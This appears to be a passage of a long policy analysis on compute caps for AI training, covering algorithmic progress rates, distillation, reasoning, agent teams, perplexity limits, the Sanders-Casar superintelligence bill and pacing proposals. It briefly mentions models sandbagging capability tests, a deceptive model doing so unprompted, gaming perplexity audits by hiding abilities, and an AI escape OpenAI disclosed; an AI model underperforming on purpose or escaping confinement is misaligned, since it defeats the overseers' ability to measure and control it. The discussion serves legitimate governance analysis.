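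The data are also limited, because companies often keep training compute secret and benchmarks stop being useful once most models do well on them. Fitting a trend to so few points can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extending that one-month gain over a year would imply a 244-million-fold improvement in compute efficiency.

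Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that the result depended on two models that had used compute inefficiently, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and partly because newer models reason for longer, using more inference compute to achieve what older ones achieved through training. But the critic predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026. Both thought that 3× per year was too low for catch-up progress, though they disagreed about how far to trust the 60× figure.

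Other researchers arrive at lower figures. Parker Whitfill pointed out that one common statistical method wrongly assumes all laboratories have equally good techniques at any given time, and that true growth could be up to nine times slower than the method implies. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

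#### Methods that work better at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's study implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations from a model and measured how much efficiency it lost. At small scale, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. That leaves a factor of more than 200 to explain.

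Much of the rest seems to come from a few methods that help more as training runs get larger. Epoch AI's account of the same research compares the modern transformer with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but this is a very long extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

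If the explanation is right, some of the seemingly steady flow of inventions is a by-product of growing compute, and a cap would interrupt it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that model, capability eventually stops growing once compute stops growing. The paper adds that researchers under a lasting limit might instead develop methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

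Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied something close to the situation under a cap. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether later models beat the limit estimated from earlier ones. The limit hardly moved on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematical reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with very rapid progress in every subject, although scores have little room to improve on a benchmark that good models have nearly mastered.

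*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) helps reconcile the findings. At the frontier, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, which mattered far more than the 7.5-fold efficiency gain from methods shared across the industry over the same period. Yet the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold. Better methods seem to have done much more to reduce the compute required for old capabilities than to create new ones.

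### How quickly a fixed cap loses its effect

If algorithmic progress continues, keeping the permitted level of capability constant means lowering the cap:

cap needed after t years = C / g^t

Here C is the original cap and g is the yearly gain from algorithmic progress. If C is 10^24 FLOP and g is 3, the cap must fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years to offset this progress. If g is 60, it must fall to about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in three to seven days.

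| Yearly gain (g) | Where the figure comes from | Cap needed after 1 year | Cap needed after 2 years | Time until it falls to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 9.8 years |
| 3 | Ho's study | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 years |
| 20 | Scher's forecast | 5.0 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 1.5 years |
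| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

MIRI would not monitor training runs below 10^22 FLOP, so after the time shown in the last column, anybody could train a model without permission that was as capable as the best one the cap had allowed at the start. Monitors would also have to look for smaller clusters over time. Scher and colleagues note that the size of cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate as the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute fell threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip after about two and a half years. Barnett writes that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if an ordinary consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

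Different rows of the table are relevant to different dangers. The fast rates at the bottom describe catching up with capabilities that somebody has already reached. Better methods would close the 500-fold gap between MIRI's cap and the largest training runs of 2025 in almost six years at threefold a year, but in about 18 months at sixtyfold. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so developers would have no existing model to copy. The slower rates are probably a better guide to how soon improved methods alone could produce one under the cap.

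Lowering the cap can also restrict narrow AI. Researchers estimate these rates mainly from language models, and methods for predicting protein shapes or the weather may not improve at the same pace. If a government lowered its cap to 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP to keep chatbots at a constant level, it would also prohibit training another AlphaFold 2, which took ten times as much compute. It would need wider exemptions for narrow systems just when small general models were becoming more dangerous.

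### Whether a cap would slow research

All these calculations assume that research continues at its usual pace. Researchers need compute for experiments, so a cap might slow their work. Barnett (2025) checked this against the historical record in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

Barnett listed 36 improvements to pre-training that were used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or three earlier models they built on. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers had described the training in detail. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it and worked out the speed of the hardware.

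Many important ideas needed very little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and a single H100 could now do that much calculation in less than a day. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible amount. Most of these make a calculation faster without changing its result, so researchers only have to test them briefly. Some of those tests still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across a large cluster, used almost no compute but needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

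About half of the improvements would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half with no more than eight H100s. These hypothetical caps were stricter than a limit on each training run, because they restricted a researcher's total compute over a period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

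However, the compute used to develop each new improvement is growing. Excluding improvements that needed negligible compute, it rose about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware speed rose 2.1-fold. If this continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap on total research compute at that level might slow progress, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP on each run would have less effect, because researchers usually reach such a total by training many smaller models.

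The study probably understates how much compute research takes. Researchers seldom report failed experiments, the first paper on an idea may not test it at full scale, and the list leaves out inventions that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. It also omits post-training, where much recent progress has happened. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, for instance by stopping unpromising experiments early, and would look for ideas they could test with little compute.

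There is better evidence that frontier companies need large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time. Researchers working at that scale might have had the idea, but they would have needed a larger model to show that it worked.

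A compute cap would slow the search for methods suited to much larger models, such as those trained with 10^26 FLOP, but developers could still improve the models they are allowed to train. A developer who obeys a limit of 10^24 FLOP needs only methods that work at that scale, and can legally test them there.

### MIRI's ban on some research

MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argue that limiting either compute or methods alone would let AI advance through the other. They worry about sudden jumps as well as gradual progress. By the estimate they use, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at a threefold improvement per year. Another such jump could come without warning. A method outside today's deep learning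 that needed far less compute could also appear without warning, and it would make a FLOP limit almost meaningless.

Inspectors would treat a new method in an approved run as evidence that someone had broken the research ban. But nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, so someone with an illegal method that was ten times as efficient could match a 10^23 FLOP run without being noticed.

Monitoring chips would reveal little of this work. Half the improvements in Barnett's list needed no more than eight H100s, and MIRI would leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. If a government recruited many of the best for a secret programme, others might notice their absence.

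Barnett's 2026 paper describes several ways the ban could fail. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state might keep inspectors out of its classified research centres, and even a state with no secret programme would have trouble proving it. Controls on human researchers would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves. A failure would also be permanent, because governments cannot make people forget a published method, even though they can seize chips. Barnett calls continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, and thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

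Instead of banning research, a government could keep lowering the cap, which is closer to what Aguirre proposes. This would avoid policing ideas, but the government would have to estimate g every year, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than 30.

### Gains outside the main training run

Developers can also make an existing model more capable without a large new training run. The main kinds of limit treat these gains very differently:

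| Source of the gain | Cap on each training run | MIRI's post-training limit (10^23 FLOP) | Aguirre's speed limit (10^20 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only in very large systems |
| Reinforcement learning | Covered if the rule counts post-training | Covered above the limit | Not covered |
| Distillation | Depends on the counting rule | Covered when it updates an existing model by more than the limit | Not covered |
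| Tools | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only in very large systems |
| Teams of agents | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the whole team exceeds the limit |

#### Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

A reasoning model works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more inference compute. Users can turn this reasoning on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the same weights, the model scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without it on the index that Scher used.

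Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on science and mathematics tests. About half of the benefit seems to come from the reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason, since models trained this way do better than the original models even when they answer straight away.

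Neither a training cap nor a post-training limit can restrict how long a finished model reasons, though a post-training limit can restrict the training that teaches a model to use the extra time well. Aguirre's speed limit applies to inference, but one conversation uses far fewer than the 50,000 H100s it allows, and a system below the limit could think for longer. Barnett notes that if a model needed a great deal of inference to become dangerous, only large clusters could supply it, and monitors would already be watching those. Ordinary use is much harder to monitor, because a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

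Reinforcement learning can also replace some pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on a general capability index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, though the timing alone cannot show how much of it they caused.

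MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP would rule out the largest post-training runs on existing models. It would still allow a run costing roughly $60,000 to $110,000 in rented chips, and some post-training techniques need very little compute for what they achieve. A 2023 study cited by Epoch AI found that a single technique usually improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would have. By combining several techniques, developers could make a permitted model considerably better without exceeding either of MIRI's limits.

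#### Distillation

A distilled model can acquire much of its teacher's ability with far less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, using 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Distillation is only one reason the gap is this small, and nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of the other causes.

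A cap covers distillation only if it counts the compute used to train the teacher model, and such a rule is hard to enforce. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a compute threshold.

Distillation can bring a small model close to the level of a larger one, however, but it can't add capabilities that no teacher model has. If the largest training run ever were 10^25 FLOP, distillation would let developers reach that run's level of capability with less compute, but it would not raise that level. MIRI's plan exempts existing models, which could serve as teachers, so the limit would be much higher than the cap suggests.

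#### Tools and teams of agents

A model can also do better if it can use a search engine, a calculator or a computer's command line. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 17.7% of questions correctly with tools on a hard test covering 100 subjects. That was more than 3 percentage points higher than its score without tools, an improvement of over a fifth. The gain depends on the task. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 earned full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems without any tools.

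Connecting a model to a search engine does not change its weights, so limits on training and post-training do not apply. If the developer first trains the model to use its tools, the limits cover that training, but they would not cover an outsider who later gave the model better tools.

Running many copies of a model at once, as a team of agents, raises capability. The most striking example is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which about 10,000 agents produced. The proof shows what a team can achieve, but not how much better the team did than one agent would have with the same total compute. Epoch AI has argued that, even with millions of virtual researchers, progress might be held back because it is hard to divide up work and combine the results.

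Aguirre's speed limit comes closest to addressing this, because it treats connected systems as one. A team of 10,000 agents would exceed the limit if each agent used more than the equivalent of five H100s on average. Many agents usually share the same chips, so a team of that size might well stay below it. A company could also stay below it by splitting the agents into smaller, unconnected teams and having a person pass results between them.

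A training cap would keep AI agents from running on much larger models, but it would not limit how many agents people could run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion could soon exist, though this is an upper bound that assumes they all run on cheap models.

### Cheaper and faster chips

Better chips make the operations allowed under a FLOP cap cheaper, though they do not increase the number allowed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year over the long run. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP that costs $1 million today would cost about $130,000 after five years and $17,000 after ten. More universities and start-ups could then afford to train models legally, up to the cap. Many more people could also afford an illegal run of 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $1.3 million after five years instead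 of $10 million.

The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of computing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

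The price of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. One reader added that investors' money may be keeping prices below cost. Price is therefore an imperfect measure of technical progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adjusts for better hardware and attributes a price fall of only 3.2-fold a year to better algorithms, for open models that reach the same score on that science test.

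A cap might somewhat slow the fall in the price of running AI models. Developers often use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run, and by one estimate it takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute to cut inference compute tenfold. Under a cap, they could do this only within the permitted total. But competition and better chips would keep lowering the price of running existing models, so users could buy longer reasoning or more agents for the same money.

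Limits on speed would also weaken as hardware improved. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6-fold. The first measure includes memory and communication between chips, which often limit how fast a model can run. A system held at 10^20 FLOP/s could therefore do more useful work with each new generation of chips.

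## Why training compute is a coarse measure of danger

A FLOP limit would be an inaccurate measure of danger even on its first day, because compute is related to danger only indirectly. Some training runs above the limit would be harmless, and some below it would be dangerous. Better methods would also weaken the cap gradually.

### A proxy for a proxy

Aguirre's phrase "a somewhat blunt tool" refers to two steps, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Heim and Koessler split the first step in two, since compute predicts a model's loss and loss predicts its capabilities, so three imperfect correlations connect compute to risk.

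Compute is a poor guide to capability when some developers use it much better than others. Falcon 180B, a 2023 language model from Abu Dhabi, was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. A year later, Meta trained Llama-3 8B with only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the Llama model easily outperforms Falcon, yet a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow Llama-3 8B and forbid Falcon. Training another model like Falcon would be illegal even though it would add no danger, since anybody can already download better ones.

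Capability is an uncertain guide to risk because harm also depends on how people use a model. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers exploit them and helps defenders fix them. Heim and Koessler add that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society copes with attacks and accidents.

Compute caps can also make the opposite error of allowing dangerous systems. The drug-design software that proposed thousands of toxic molecules was dangerous if misused, but it used far less compute than any proposed cap would allow. Advocates can fairly answer that their cap is meant to stop superintelligence, not poisons. But training compute also fails to capture differences between large general models. Hooker notes that two models can have the same FLOP count even if only one has had safety training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute,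 according to Ansari, so somebody could remove a model's safeguards with very little compute.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker, a computer scientist, concluded that the reporting thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's order were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker mainly argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Over two years, the best score on a public leaderboard for models with at most 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77%, and a growing number of larger models did worse than the best small one.

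Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Coding ability has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved erratically. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, and regulators have to extrapolate the furthest, to models that nobody has built. Neither the EU nor the United States had explained why it chose its particular compute threshold.

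Hooker writes that fixed limits work well for things like blood alcohol because the underlying pattern barely changes from year to year. For AI, the essay instead recommends a relative rule, under which regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index that combines several measures of risk. This is a sensible way to assign inspectors, but it would be a strange way to ban models, because it would forbid a share of them each year however safe they were.

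Heim and Koessler replied later in 2024 that Hooker had raised relevant problems but had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds. They agree that compute is a crude proxy, but think a regulator should use crude measures to trigger light, provisional duties and more precise measures to trigger heavier, final ones. American environmental officials similarly check whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a set level before they order a full risk assessment. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

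### The dispute since 2024

Hooker was right that developers would find ways to improve models without larger training runs. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute now looks like a mistake. They gave it partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and never more than about 14%, in the large models they knew of. They also expected later improvements to be incremental. But GPT-5 took less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5, so a cap set between the two would have allowed the better model.

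Compute has held up better as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article from the time of GPT-4, argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception, but it was still very large by ordinary standards, and a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP would almost certainly have covered OpenAI. Hooker had also worried that the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have no practical effect because no model in use had reached it, but by July 2026 a handful had.

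Figures published in November 2026 by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggest that loss tracks major advances in capability fairly well. They also show OpenAI's losses falling much faster in 2026 than before, apparently in part because of more efficient use of compute. If so, the correlation between compute and loss has weakened, while the one between loss and capability has survived. Hooker's doubt about prediction still applies, because the figures connect a level of loss with mathematical breakthroughs only after the breakthroughs had happened.

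### Whether a filter can justify a ban

A reporting threshold can tolerate many false alarms because a second step corrects them. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can still try to show that it poses no systemic risk. A cap has no such step. If developers planned 100 training runs above the limit and only one would produce a dangerous model, a cap would also block the other 99, whereas a reporting rule would only require some tests and paperwork for them.

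A ban that blocks 99 useful models and one dangerous one could still be worthwhile if the dangerous model would cause human extinction, but not if the worst outcome were a serious cyberattack that people could recover from. The case for a ban therefore depends on how severe the danger is, not on how accurately compute measures it. It also requires some reason to believe that one of the hundred training runs is dangerous, which can't be determined from FLOP counts.

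Regulators would also find it hard to tell whether a cap was too low. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to raise a reporting threshold if tests show that the models above it are fairly safe. But under a cap, nobody trains models above the limit, so nobody can test them.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* gives compute thresholds an even smaller role. It accepts them as a temporary way to get a few large companies to talk to the government, but expects them to be ineffective for any rule that imposes real costs on developers. Heim and Koessler would rely more on compute if the threshold were high enough to affect only a handful of well-resourced companies. They also think that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP fits this advice much better than MIRI's limit of 10^24.

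Advocates reply that compute, though a crude measure, can be checked before training, unlike capability. Keep the Future Human calls the cap a "hard backstop" and describes building a system first and judging its safety afterwards as "a dangerous road". A company that has spent a fortune on a model will be under great pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it. The escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 also shows that testing a dangerous model can be dangerous.

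The reply is convincing if a model might do irreversible harm before anyone finishes testing it. For other dangers, a government could let developers train the model under tight security and decide about its release later. Being able to measure compute early explains why somebody might accept it as a guide to risk even though it is a poor one, but doesn't make it more accurate.

### How the alternatives compare

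Interest in limiting capability directly grew during 2026. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports that several speakers at The Curve, a conference of AI executives, officials and campaigners, said in October that the intelligence of future systems may need to be limited. They gave few details, and Newton notes that there is not yet a way to enforce such a limit.

The table compares four measures such a limit could be based on: training compute, capability tests, perplexity (how well a model predicts text), and the "precursor" traits in a bill before the US Congress.

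| Measure | Known before training? | Hard to game? | Close to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Fairly, if the counting rules are tight | No |
| Capability tests | No, forecasts are unreliable | No | Closer, if the tests are good |
| Perplexity | Partly, developers can forecast it and check it during training | Only with competent auditors | A little closer than compute |
| Precursor traits | No | Depends on how courts read them | Closest |

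#### Capability tests

Tests measure what a model can do, so this doesn't have to be inferred from its training compute. The risk still has to be inferred from those capabilities. Heim and Koessler would test models that exceed a compute threshold.

Tests can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change the result, and a model that fails today may succeed once it has better tools. Companies can choose tests that suit them or make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A deceptive model might do the same without being told to. An outside inspector also needs far more access and expertise to check a test result than to check a count of chip-hours.

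The record of voluntary commitments is another reason for doubt. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says none of them has taken meaningful steps to back this up. A legal limit would be harder to ignore, but it would still depend on the same tests.

#### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

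On 22 November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity. During a test, the model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The score depends on the probability it gave to the token that really did come next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

A perfect predictor would score zero, and a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. The score is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws, so a perplexity limit avoids the unreliable step of estimating loss from compute.

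overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts them into the typical (geometric average) probability given to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
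| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki suggests that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. The post does not say which abilities the next range of loss will bring, so inferring danger from loss remains guesswork.

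A perplexity limit has a large advantage over a compute cap because nobody has to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress and keep lowering the cap to match. If a new method lets developers reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, they also reach the limit with a tenth of the compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress and quotes a commentator who thinks it is much better than compute alone for this reason.

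Companies' losses per token can't be compared directly, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. If one company divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, the first model's loss per token is 0.80, while the second's is 0.65 and appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models seem closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy, and it is, because an auditor can divide the total loss by the number of words instead.

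Deliberate cheating is more troublesome. Companies normally want their models to score well, but under a perplexity limit they would gain from scoring badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but there are probably subtler ones. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might need to train the model a little further to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

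The limit also applies only to pre-training. A model can solve harder problems by reasoning at length before answering, without any improvement in its perplexity. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider scheme, but prefer other ways of slowing development. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman is more critical and would rather limit AI research than the models it produces.

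#### Precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

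The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence in two ways (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). A system qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which many people would call human-level AI. The second definition also covers any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level, so a developer could not avoid the ban by leaving the last stage of training to others.

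The bill also bans systems that show even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. These traits match what advocates of a cap fear much more closely than a FLOP count does. The ban would cover a small model that could automate AI research, but probably not a huge model that could only translate.

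But a developer cannot know before training whether a model will show such a trait, and the bill bans possession as well as release. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release attributes both abilities to today's models. On that reading, the leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. The article also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimates that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. A court would have to decide whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

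The penalties make vague wording more serious. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Cautious developers would therefore stay well away from anything that might count as a precursor, and each would have to guess how far was enough. With a compute cap, they would know whether they were complying, even if the limit was badly chosen.

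In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would focus on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. It would drop most of the other provisions, but lawmakers would still need to say how much help from AI makes ordinary research count as self-improvement. The current bill uses the term once and doesn't define it.

### What advocates pair with a cap

Few advocates rely on compute alone. Aguirre and MIRI both add other measures to deal with particular gaps:

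| Gap in a training cap | Measure that addresses it | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless runs above the limit | Exemptions for uses such as medicine | MIRI |
| Better methods below the limit | Restrictions on research | MIRI |
| Surprises during a permitted run | Tests during training, with power to pause | MIRI |
| Very fast or very large systems at run time | A limit on FLOP/s | Aguirre |
| Powerful general systems below the limit | Strict liability, licences and court orders to halt | Aguirre |
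| Designs that are dangerous at any size | Specific bans | Aguirre |

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says it would be wise to forbid systems that replicate and evolve, can improve themselves without human help, or are designed to escape confinement or deceive. These traits resemble the precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill. Court orders would work faster than a licensing system, because a judge could stop a training run that endangered the public before a regulator had finished writing its standards.

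Licences, exemptions and pauses during training all require somebody to judge what a system can do or how safe it is, and the cap was supposed to avoid the need for such judgements. The cap limits the damage if those judgements are wrong, but only while the most dangerous systems still need large amounts of compute. Aguirre accepts that compute could one day become largely irrelevant, and says governments would then need detailed rules based on capability or risk instead.

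## How much time a cap buys and how it ends

Better methods begin to weaken a cap as soon as it takes effect, so its value depends on how long it delays dangerous systems and on what people do in the meantime.

### What the time is for

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes between the abilities to build more capable AI safely, to measure how risky a further step would be, and to hold back. A cap provides only the third, and it is useful if researchers and testers improve the other two while it lasts. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, hopes that AI systems can do much of the safety research because human researchers are scarce and slow, though the AI systems would need time too.

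Anthropic's chief executive thinks slowing down would be more useful now than in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that it made little sense then because models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers had little to study. Researchers can now learn from models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on this research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. It would also give the public time to debate how society should use AI.

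The AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two is enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small would take many years. Dean and Larsen would therefore use a one-year delay mainly to establish a more durable policy, such as an international agreement. Governments might manage that in a year even if researchers could not solve the technical problem.

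Companies could also waste the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that they should use it to install serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the start moved from November 2026 to January 2027. A commenter on that post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks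 on post-training anyway.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right, because six weeks is a long time in a commercial race, but Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods.

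In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. The legislation would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

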